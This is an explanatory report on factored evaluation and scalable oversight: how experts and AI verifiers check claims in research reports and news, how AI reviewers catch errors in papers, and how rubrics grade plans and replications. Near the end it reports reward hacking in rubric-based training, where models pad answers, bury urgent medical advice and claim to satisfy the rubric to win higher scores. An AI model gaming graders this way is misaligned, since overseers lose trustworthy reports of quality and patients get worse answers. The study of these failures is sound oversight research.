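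But accuracy fell from 86.0% to 81.8%. When the model wrote the same kind of subquestions and answers in a single context, accuracy was 85.6%, so most of the drop came from hiding the context, not from breaking up the question. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that this single-context version was less faithful than the one with hidden context, and that biased prompts swayed its answers more than those from ordinary reasoning. Developers who want reasoning that an overseer can check step by step may therefore have to accept somewhat worse answers, and accuracy could fall further for work in which each part needs more of the whole.

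## Experts and AI verifiers on research reports and news

An AI agent writes a deep research report by searching and combining many sources. The claims in such a report look much like those in a biography. One report stated that typical soils affected by people contain about one antibiotic resistance gene for every 1,000 bacterial cells. Like the claim that Edda Torvik died in Oslo, this claim is short and makes sense by itself, but no encyclopedia article settles it. A checker has to find the relevant studies, convert their units and decide whether the sampled soils are typical. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single hard claim can take hours to check and one report can contain hundreds of claims.

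### Specialists checking claims in their own fields

Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students in fields such as public health, education and control theory. Each student wrote six research questions in areas where they had already published peer-reviewed work. Three AI systems wrote reports on these questions, and each student picked the one report from each system that they felt most confident about checking. The students then checked about 40 claims per report against the published literature. In selecting these claims, the researchers favoured ones that mattered to the report's argument and ones that an AI checker had marked as doubtful.

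About a quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. The researchers made the unsupported ones by introducing an error into real sentences from the reports. This saved a lot of work because they only had to confirm that the change made the sentence wrong. The supported ones were sentences that made a narrow point and cited a source. A language model and then a person checked that the source supported each sentence. The researchers aimed for one supported claim to every four unsupported ones, and the final test set had 23 supported and 120 unsupported. After the students saw how the researchers had made these claims, they agreed with 99.3% of the answers.

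Working alone, the specialists judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8%). Someone who rejected every claim would have got 120 right, because only 23 were true. At most 23 of the specialists' 56 mistakes could have been rejections of true claims, so they must have accepted at least 33 of the 120 false ones.

The mix of claims was unusual, though. Only 27% of the reports' unaltered claims turned out to be unsupported, so a specialist who trusted most sentences, which is sensible with real reports, would do badly on the test. The 60.8% figure measures how well specialists notice subtle planted errors, and their accuracy on ordinary sentences is probably higher.

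The result is still discouraging for anyone who hopes experts can supervise AI systems by checking one claim at a time. Lack of expertise could explain why Elicit's contractors agreed on only 38% of unsupported claims, but these students were specialists who had chosen the reports themselves, and they received full pay only if they passed the hidden tests.

Adding more specialists may not help much either. In a pilot, Huang and colleagues found that experts became slower and less accurate even slightly outside their own topic. For example, someone who trained language models with reinforcement learning struggled with a report on models that look up documents before answering. Second checkers from neighbouring specialties also tended to defer to the first, so the two could agree and both be wrong.

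### Errors that one search result can reveal

The planted errors followed a list of 22 kinds that the researchers had compiled from mistakes in real reports. The kinds fall into three classes: errors in collecting evidence, analysing it and generalising from it.

| Class | Original claim | Altered claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collecting | A 2025 paper found that mobile pieces of DNA spread resistance genes in soil. A 2012 paper noted that soil bacteria's own resistance genes move less. | The two papers have swapped findings. |
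| Analysing | Soils contain about one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells. | One cell in 300 carries a resistance gene. |
| Generalising | Among 245 users of the language app Duolingo, persistence was one of several factors associated with better listening scores. | Persistence was the primary factor, and motivation and age had little influence. |

Suppose a verifier receives one of the altered claims and a single search snippet. The wrong number is the easiest to catch because a snippet with the original figure contradicts it, just as the encyclopedia contradicts the date of Torvik's moss survey. The verifier can also catch the swapped papers if the snippet names the paper it describes. If the snippet gives only the finding, the claim will seem supported.

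The overstated claim about Duolingo is harder to check, because a snippet showing that persistent learners scored higher is consistent with both the original and the altered version. To reject the altered version, the verifier needs the results for motivation and age, which may be several pages away in the same paper.

Some of the other errors on the list are almost impossible to catch this way. A report may leave out a larger study with conflicting results, or treat one small study as proof. The snippet can then be accurate and support the claim, because the problem is in evidence the verifier never retrieved. One of the real reports called reinforcement learning the "most promising approach" to scheduling construction projects in changing conditions. Papers that describe it as promising are easy to find, but the specialist marked the claim as inconclusive because recent surveys still treated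 older methods as state of the art, and few studies had compared the methods directly. The claim is locally checkable only if the small context includes a survey of the field.

### Judging disputes instead of labelling from scratch

Huang and colleagues responded by letting AI verifiers challenge the experts' answers. Their procedure, called audit-then-score, has four steps:

1. An AI verifier judges each claim, with the report as context.
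2. Where it disagrees with the current answer, it submits its own verdict and evidence.
3. An auditor compares this case with the reasons recorded for the current answer, and changes the answer if the verifier's case is stronger.
4. The researchers score the verifier against the updated answers.

The specialists acted as auditors for three verifiers, each stronger than the last. They didn't know how good the verifiers were, and the researchers told them that both they and the verifiers made mistakes. The specialists' accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

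The published percentages for the first audit correspond to these numbers of claims:

| Who was right before the audit | Claims | Specialist right afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 64 | 64 |
| Only the verifier | 40 | 32 |
| Only the specialist | 23 | 19 |
| Neither | 16 | 0 |

The verifier alone was right about 73% of the claims, so the specialists did better after the audit than they or the verifier had done alone. They reached the right answer in 51 of the 63 disputes. Someone who labels a claim from scratch has to find the decisive evidence in the literature, while an auditor compares two cases that already include evidence. Ought had made a similar point when it moved to factored evaluation.

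A test with AI auditors supports this explanation. When a weaker verifier audited a stronger one, the result was about as accurate as when the stronger one audited the weaker. Huang and colleagues conclude that the available evidence limits auditing more than the auditor's skill does.

The main weakness is in the last row of the table, the 16 cases where the specialist and the verifier were both wrong. The audit corrected none of them, because only a dispute prompted a second look. A stronger verifier could flag some of these errors in a later round, but errors that every verifier shares with the specialist would never be flagged.

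The experiment also had no group of specialists who rechecked their answers without AI help, so extra time and familiarity may explain part of the gain. These verifiers were trying to be right, whereas one of the experts in Ought's experiments was trying to mislead the judge, which is closer to what worries people who plan to oversee very capable systems.

Less expert auditors may also trust the AI too much. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had online workers check sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Workers who saw an AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence relied on it too heavily. Those who saw only search results and quotations did better: the evidence improved their accuracy when the AI was right and didn't reduce it when the AI was wrong. Accuracy reached 91.3% when the AI judged the sentences it was confident about and workers who saw only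 the evidence judged the rest, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. But the help stopped working as people gained practice. Audit-then-score shows auditors the verdict along with the evidence. Of the 23 answers that specialists got right and the verifier got wrong, only four changed for the worse, but auditors who know less about the subject might give way more often.

Auditing the test set took specialists less time than labelling it. The initial labels took 65.5% of their total time, and the three audits together took 34.5%. Specialists had to review 621 claims at the start, then 361, 247 and 182 in the successive audits. Skipping some disputes saves more time but loses some of the improvement. In a simulation, auditing three-quarters of the disputes in each round led to a final accuracy of 89.5%, while auditing a quarter led to 76.2%.

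### A verifier that reads the whole report

The strongest verifiers in these audits were versions of one that Huang and colleagues built themselves. This verifier reads the whole report to interpret a claim, runs several searches, and summarises the documents it finds. It then queries each document in detail, since a summary may omit the figure or condition that matters. If the evidence is still insufficient, it searches again.

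Using GPT-4.1, this verifier was right about 83.4% of the test claims, 27.5 percentage points more than SAFE, which judges single facts from search snippets. The last column below is calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall. GPT-Researcher is an existing research agent that the researchers adapted to check claims.

| Verifier | Cost per claim | Accuracy | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted |
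| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE | negligible | 55.9% | 41% | about 20% |
| GPT-Researcher | $0.18 | 69.1% | 99% | about 78% |
| DeepFact, one claim at a time | $1.16 | 83.4% | 88% | about 23% |
| DeepFact, five related claims together | $0.30 | 77.9% | 88% | about 38% |
| DeepFact, ten related claims together | $0.21 | 76.3% | 89% | about 44% |

SAFE did badly because it rejected most of the true claims. About 61% of the test claims were supported, so accepting every claim would have been more accurate. But SAFE accepted slightly fewer unsupported claims than the DeepFact verifier did. Switching to the better verifier would therefore give an overseer no extra protection against false claims, though they would no longer have to throw out most of the true ones.

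Some of SAFE's rejections probably come from the aggregation rule. In this comparison, a sentence failed if SAFE rejected any of the facts in it, so each additional fact gave SAFE another chance to reject a correct sentence by mistake. The verifiers also differed in how much they searched and whether they read full documents. The 27.5-point lead therefore doesn't measure only the value of reading the whole report.

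Another reason to be careful with the lead is that the DeepFact verifier supplied the challenges in the last two audits. The specialists changed some answers in response to its arguments before the researchers used those answers to score it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates can fit the answers to a verifier's way of reasoning, and they plan further checks by experts. The hidden claims avoid this problem because their answers were known in advance.

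Cost matters much more here than for biographies, where human checkers cost 10 to 15 cents per claim. At $1.16 per claim, checking a report with 300 claims would cost about $350. Checking related claims in groups of five lets the verifier reuse its evidence and reduces the cost by about three-quarters. However, the share of unsupported claims it accepts rises from about 23% to 38%. Huang and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as minor, but an overseer may disagree, because nearly all of the loss comes from accepting more unsupported claims.

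Even the careful version can rely too much on its evidence. One report stated that some researchers had trained dedicated models to grade long texts, and cited a paper that said so. The verifier accepted the claim. A human expert followed the paper's own reference and found that the original work had used existing language models as judges. A source cited in a research report may itself need checking, whereas a biography checker usually looks no further than Wikipedia, even though Wikipedia can also be wrong.

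### News and the meaning of "most"

Political news has the opposite difficulty. The evidence is often public and easy to read, but experts disagree about whether it is enough. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) had specialists with fact-checking experience judge claims from AI systems' answers about politics and current events. The specialists saw the user's question, the full answer and its date, and could search for evidence. Their instructions were to mark a claim false only if clear evidence contradicted it, and to mark ambiguous claims true.

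The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often people disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On a test set of about 300 claims, the specialist fact-checkers scored only 0.39 when judging whether claims were true. Other experts on the same project scored 0.83 when they sorted sources into types such as journalism and scholarship, and 0.72 when they followed detailed rules to judge whether an answer was politically neutral.

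An alpha of 0.39 means that the specialists disagreed 39% less often than would be expected by chance. The researchers had arranged for a fifth of the test claims to be unsupported. If two people each marked a fifth of the claims false at random, they would disagree on 32% of them (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). An alpha of 0.39 would then mean disagreeing on about 20%.

Most of these disagreements were about how strictly to read a claim. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two specialists can find the same speeches and votes and still disagree about whether these show that most states hold this view, or say so openly. The claim is already short and self-contained, so replacing pronouns or splitting the sentence further won't help, and someone still has to decide how much evidence "most" requires.

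People may also overlook such words. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that an AI judge had marked false and the specialists had marked true. In 60% of these cases, the AI judge was right or had identified a real ambiguity. For instance, one answer said "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained. If the rule that ambiguous claims count as true were used in training, a model could improve its score by making its claims vaguer.

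The choice of aggregation rule also affected the rankings. According to the AI judge, 3.6% of the claims in an average answer from Grok 4.3 were false, compared with 4.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. But Grok made more claims per answer, and it did slightly worse by the weakest-link rule, with at least one false claim in 42.9% of its answers, compared with 41.1% of Claude's.

### Finding errors in whole scientific papers

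Researchers have also tested whether AI systems can find errors in a complete paper without being told which claims to check. In May 2025, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a set of 83 published papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had confirmed. Even the best model, OpenAI's o3, found just 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a known error.

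Newer systems do much better. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) used the 29 errors in SPOT's proofs and equations from mathematics and computer science. Its grading was more lenient about wording, so the scores aren't directly comparable with o3's. Other researchers plant errors in papers, which gives them more cases, but planted errors may not reflect the mistakes scientists make. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 357 errors in recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) covered eight fields, and *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers.

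| Test | Best result from one model reading the paper | Best result from a specialised reviewing system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jayaram and colleagues, real errors in proofs and equations | 55% | 90% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 61% | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 81% | 77% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, eight fields | 60% | 72% |
| Litvak, psychology | 71% | 57% |

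The specialised systems did better in three of the five comparisons. Several of them divide the work, but the most successful ones keep a lot of context. The Google tool used by Jayaram and colleagues assigns sections of a paper to separate reviewers and gives every reviewer the full paper. The best system that Nguyen and colleagues tested reads one passage at a time, along with the neighbouring passages and a running summary of definitions, assumptions and claims. It found 85% of the errors in experimental design and analysis and 83% of the false claims, while a single reading by the same model found 67% of each. For local errors in equations, the results were almost the same (47% and 46%).

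This suggests that the summary helped with errors that depend on distant parts of the paper. The system also writes many more comments than a single reading produces, which may explain some of the gain. Another system in the same study gave sections to separate reviewers working in parallel and found 21% of the errors, while a single reading by the same model found 31%. But that system reports only its most important comments, so the lower rate may not be due to splitting the paper.

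Outside evidence helped most with checking citations. In the astrophysics papers, Zubeldia and colleagues found that their own system, which has to retrieve and read the cited papers, caught 47% of the errors about what those papers said, while no other system caught more than 27%. One of the others, a general-purpose agent, could have downloaded the papers but never did. In machine learning, where the models seemed to have learned the literature already, requiring retrieval gave no clear advantage.

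A reviewing system also has to avoid false alarms, which waste people's time. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker that reported 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers. Researchers confirmed 263 of these mistakes, or 83%. In a separate test, the checker found 60% of the planted errors. For most systems that Zubeldia and colleagues tested, fewer than 10% of the reported problems were clearly false. Mathematical objections were much less reliable. Among the stronger systems, an automatic check judged 30% of these objections false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

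Missing information was the hardest to notice in Litvak's test. Together, the systems found 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they all missed were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the details of the study's advance registration and a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the ones that worked. A careful reviewer would have asked about the missing information, but the deletions left no false sentence for the systems to find.

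## Grading plans and research work against lists of criteria

An evaluator can catch omissions by using a rubric, a list written in advance of what the work should contain. If Litvak's reviewing systems had used a rubric that included "The paper says where the authors registered the study", they would probably have detected the deletion. Grading with a rubric is a form of factored evaluation, because a verifier judges the work on each criterion and an aggregation rule combines the verdicts into a grade.

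A fact-checking program takes its claims from the text, whereas a rubric's criteria come from the evaluator. The evaluator can require things the author never mentioned, but only by thinking of them in advance. A rubric for biographies of scientists might cover degrees, publications and dates, and still miss Edda Torvik's forged moss specimens because nobody thought of forgery. An evaluator can also write a criterion about the whole work, which matters most for plans, because their parts can each be fine and still not fit together.

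### A trip that fails only as a whole

Suppose a historian has €900 and three days to see Torvik's specimens in Bergen and her student records in Leipzig. An AI system plans the trip, and a verifier checks each item in the plan separately.

| Item | Separate check | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flight to Bergen, landing Monday at 11:00 | seats available | €210 |
| Herbarium in Bergen, Monday 14:00 to 16:00 | open | free |
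| Hotel in Bergen, Monday night | room available | €160 |
| Flight to Leipzig, landing Tuesday at 15:30 | seats available | €290 |
| Archive in Leipzig, Tuesday 16:00 to 18:00 | open | free |
| Hotel in Leipzig, Tuesday night | room available | €120 |
| Flight home, Wednesday at 10:00 | seats available | €190 |

Every item passes, but the trip costs €970, which is €70 over budget. It also takes an hour to get from the airport to the archive, so the historian would arrive half an hour late. Coverage fails because both problems come from how the items combine. A cheaper flight or a cheaper hotel could save the €70, but a verifier who sees only the flight or only the hotel has no reason to reject it.

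Repairs to a plan can cause new problems, unlike most corrections to a biography. An earlier flight to Leipzig fixes the timing, but if it costs €60 more, it puts the trip €130 over budget. Moving the archive visit to Wednesday morning makes it clash with the flight home. Research plans can fail because of similar conflicts, for example when four experiments each need the same machine for two months and the laboratory has it for only six months.

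### Single constraints and complete plans

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TravelPlanner*, tested language models on 1,225 travel requests. Each plan had to satisfy eight commonsense constraints, such as scheduling activities in the city where the traveller is that day, as well as the user's stated needs, such as a budget or a type of room. In the easier version of the test, the researchers gave the model all the information it needed. GPT-4-Turbo, the best model at the time, scored as follows:

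| Kind of constraint | Single constraints met | Plans that met all of them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commonsense | 80.6% | 15.2% |
| The user's stated needs | 44.3% | 23.1% |
| Both kinds together | not reported | 4.4% |

When GPT-4-Turbo had to search for the information itself, only 0.6% of its plans met every constraint.

Simple arithmetic explains most of the gap between the two columns, so the gap is weak evidence that parts of a plan interfere with each other. If a plan had an independent 80.6% chance of meeting each of the eight commonsense constraints, it would meet all eight about 18% of the time, close to the actual 15.2%. A biography with eight claims would show a similar gap.

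Results for individual constraints are better evidence of the difficulty with plans. Some accommodation required a minimum number of nights, and GPT-4-Turbo met this constraint in only 29% to 37% of plans, depending on the difficulty of the request. It met each of the other seven commonsense constraints at least 56% of the time. It stayed within budget in 25% to 37% of plans. Xie and colleagues call minimum stays and budgets global constraints because a model has to consider how each choice affects later ones.

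Newer models are much better at this. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder successor with 533 solvable requests and 267 impossible ones. GPT-5.6, the best of the 15 models tested, produced a plan that passed every check for 46.2% of the solvable requests, while the median model did so for 6.6%. GPT-5.6 had few problems with budgets and left too little travel time on only 13.3% of the requests.

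GPT-5.6 still handled badly the needs that travellers hadn't stated, such as the facilities that a disabled traveller or a family with children would require. It failed on 53.7% of the requests where these applied. A program scores these needs by comparing the bookings with a fixed list of facilities for each of 13 types of traveller. A model may therefore lose credit for a hotel that would suit the traveller for a reason that isn't on the list.

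### Replicating a research paper

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) used rubrics to grade a much larger piece of work. AI agents had to replicate the experiments in 20 machine-learning papers without using the original code. Grading one attempt by hand took experts tens of hours.

The researchers wrote each rubric with one of the paper's original authors, as a tree with the whole replication at the top and the paper's main contributions below it. They split the requirements until an expert who knew the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. Each of the resulting 8,316 criteria tests whether the agent wrote the right code, whether the code ran, or whether the results matched the paper's. Meeting all the requirements under a heading is supposed to mean that the heading is met too, so the designers themselves had to make sure that the requirements covered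 everything in the heading.

A verifier gives each criterion at the bottom of the tree a 1 or a 0. The score of every requirement above is the weighted average of those directly below it:

$$s_{\text{parent}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose a rubric gives a weight of 3 to the code, 2 to running the experiments and 1 to matching the results. An agent that meets 80% of the code criteria, runs half the experiments and matches none of the results scores (3 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.5 + 0) / 6, or 57%, although it has replicated nothing. Starace and colleagues wanted partial credit to measure gradual improvement. Only 566 of their 8,316 criteria concern matching results, though these may carry more weight.

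To test AI judges, the researchers graded attempts at five papers by hand. The judge they chose, based on OpenAI's o3-mini, agreed with the human verdicts on 83% of criteria. Its F1 score was also 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. The judge cost about $66 per attempt, while an expert would cost an estimated $1,200. At this accuracy, it would give about 70 wrong verdicts per attempt on an average rubric of 416 criteria, far too many for a weakest-link rule.

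The judge also had far more context than Ought's film-review judges. For each criterion, it received the paper, nearby parts of the rubric and the relevant files from the agent's work. PaperBench therefore doesn't show that a judge can grade research from small isolated pieces. The researchers note that the criteria wouldn't need to be split as finely if the judge were more reliable.

In the main 2025 test, the best agent, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, people with doctoral training in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%.

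Agents have improved a lot since then. In *PAPERBENCHX*, Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) set agents 93 replication tasks in fields such as antenna design, chemistry and robotics, and reran every submission from scratch before grading it. The scores aren't comparable with PaperBench's because the tasks and rubrics differ. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra had the best average, 59.1%, but scored above 90% on only 13 tasks. On 71 of the 93 tasks, no agent scored above 90%.

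The agents were better at building and running simulations than at producing results that supported the paper's claim. Across the ten agents, 304 attempts scored at least 80% on both building and running, but only 53 of these scored above 90% overall. In one task on an optical component, GPT-6-Astra got full marks for running the simulation and 41.9% for validating the result. An overseer can't tell from an average score of 59% whether a published finding holds up.

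### Rubrics for research plans

Running every proposed experiment would be too slow and expensive for training. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) therefore had models write plans and rewarded them for meeting criteria drawn from published papers. One language model read a paper, described the problem its authors had faced, and wrote 15 criteria for a good plan, and another model selected the best ten.

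One problem was to improve the instructions given to language models for using software tools. The criteria included full automation, a way to decide when to stop revising the instructions, and a trial-and-error approach modelled on how people learn to use tools. A good plan could work without that last feature. Criteria drawn from one successful paper can penalise a different approach that would also work.

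The model being trained was not given the criteria. A copy of the original model graded each plan using the criteria and a reference solution. A criterion counted as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan also met seven general guidelines, including low cost and consistency with the overall plan. The reward was the share of criteria satisfied, minus 1 if the plan was longer than 750 words or in the wrong format.

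Twenty-five machine-learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans from the original and trained models for 100 research goals, with three experts for each goal.

| What the experts compared | Trained model preferred |
| --- | --- |
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Meeting the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Likely research outcome | 73.4% |
| Clarity about what to do | 43.7% |
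| Feasibility | 36.4% |

This is real evidence that training on a rubric can improve work as well as scores, because the experts judged complete plans. But nobody carried out the plans, and the experts preferred the original model's plans on feasibility, as the trip example would suggest. An extra control experiment may be sensible and satisfy another criterion, but a plan with many such additions is too much work for a graduate student.

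The model's own grades also became misleading after about 120 training steps, when they kept rising but those from a stronger grader, Claude 4 Sonnet, no longer kept pace. The original model graded the plans as increasingly efficient, while Claude graded them as less efficient over time. Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100 for their main results. They point out that developers training the most capable model would have no stronger grader and would need human experts for this check.

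### Higher scores and worse answers

More recent studies have found cases where training on a rubric made the work worse. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using a verifier that agreed with three leading models on 92% of criteria. With the rubric, those three models preferred the trained model's answer for 85.8% of questions, but without it they preferred the original model's answer for 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer.

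The weighting of the rubrics encouraged this. In a sample of nearly 13,000 criteria, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was for being correct or avoiding something undesirable. An evaluator can list the facts a good answer needs much more easily than all the ways an answer could mislead.

Adding up the criteria can do damage too. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and graded its answers on separate criteria that doctors had written. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares several ways of using the same training criteria, with a language model applying both sets:

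| Training reward | Score on detailed rubrics | Score on the doctors' separate criteria |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria judged separately and added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same, with a lower length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Criteria in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with conditions for failure | 35.0 | 36.8 |

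When the scores for each criterion were added up, an answer could make up for failing to send a patient to hospital by reminding them to drink water. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the doctors' two criteria. One of these was that the advice to seek care shouldn't be buried in text. Shorter answers hardly helped. Grouping the same criteria, without changing their wording, recovered about a third of the loss.

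Judging the whole list at once did at least as well as grouping the criteria, which suggests that giving separate credit for each criterion caused much of the harm. But on science questions, only the rewritten groups recovered much of the loss. No reward in the table restored the medical model's original score on the doctors' criteria. In creative writing, even the added-up criteria improved the answers on the corresponding measure, so the harm depends on the task.

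Models can also exploit the judge. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes answers that earned high scores partly by claiming to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. Late in one training run, for 41.2% of prompts, all eight answers received full marks, so the rubric could no longer distinguish between them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found that quality on tasks outside the training material rose and then fell. It proposes leaving out a random selection of criteria at each step, so the model never trains on exactly the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes finding and repairing defects in the rubric before training.

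### Criteria about how the parts fit together

Defenders of rubrics can reply that many of these failures come from badly written criteria. An evaluator who foresees a conflict between parts can write a criterion for it. Two criteria would be enough to reject the trip to Bergen and Leipzig: the total cost must be at most €900, and the traveller must be able to reach each appointment before it starts. The evaluator doesn't have to list all 21 pairs of the seven items, because one rule about travel time covers them.

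Qi and colleagues use rules like these, which an ordinary program applies without a language model. For every solvable request, they also supply a plan that passes all the checks. Factored evaluation can therefore handle a joint constraint very well when a program can calculate how the parts interact. The check's context includes every price in the plan, but a list of prices is short.

Criteria can also record which requirements depend on others. In PaperBench, later requirements depend on earlier ones, but the rubrics don't specify which, and its designers suggest adding dependency graphs. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a method that marks some criteria as prerequisites, so an answer can't earn full credit for a later step when an earlier one is missing. The paper's own rewritten groups of criteria include failure conditions, such as delaying urgent care, that cancel the credit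 for a whole group. Before any training, adding a needless high-risk test to an answer barely changed the ordinary reward but lowered the reward with these conditions by 5.8 points.

AI verifiers often accept a criterion with several requirements when the answer meets only some of them. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the verifier had overlooked one of the required elements in a third of about 53,000 wrongly credited criteria. The study doesn't report how common criteria with several requirements were, so they may not be harder to grade correctly than others. But grouping criteria so that they must all be met produces more of them.

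A harder problem for defenders of factored evaluation is that a verifier may need to understand much of the plan to apply a criterion about the whole. Goel and colleagues' guideline that each part should be consistent with the overall plan is sensible, but applying it takes much the same judgement that splitting up the evaluation was meant to avoid. An overseer with no expertise can add up seven prices, but to decide whether ten experiments would together answer a research question, they have to understand what each experiment could show and what the others would leave open.
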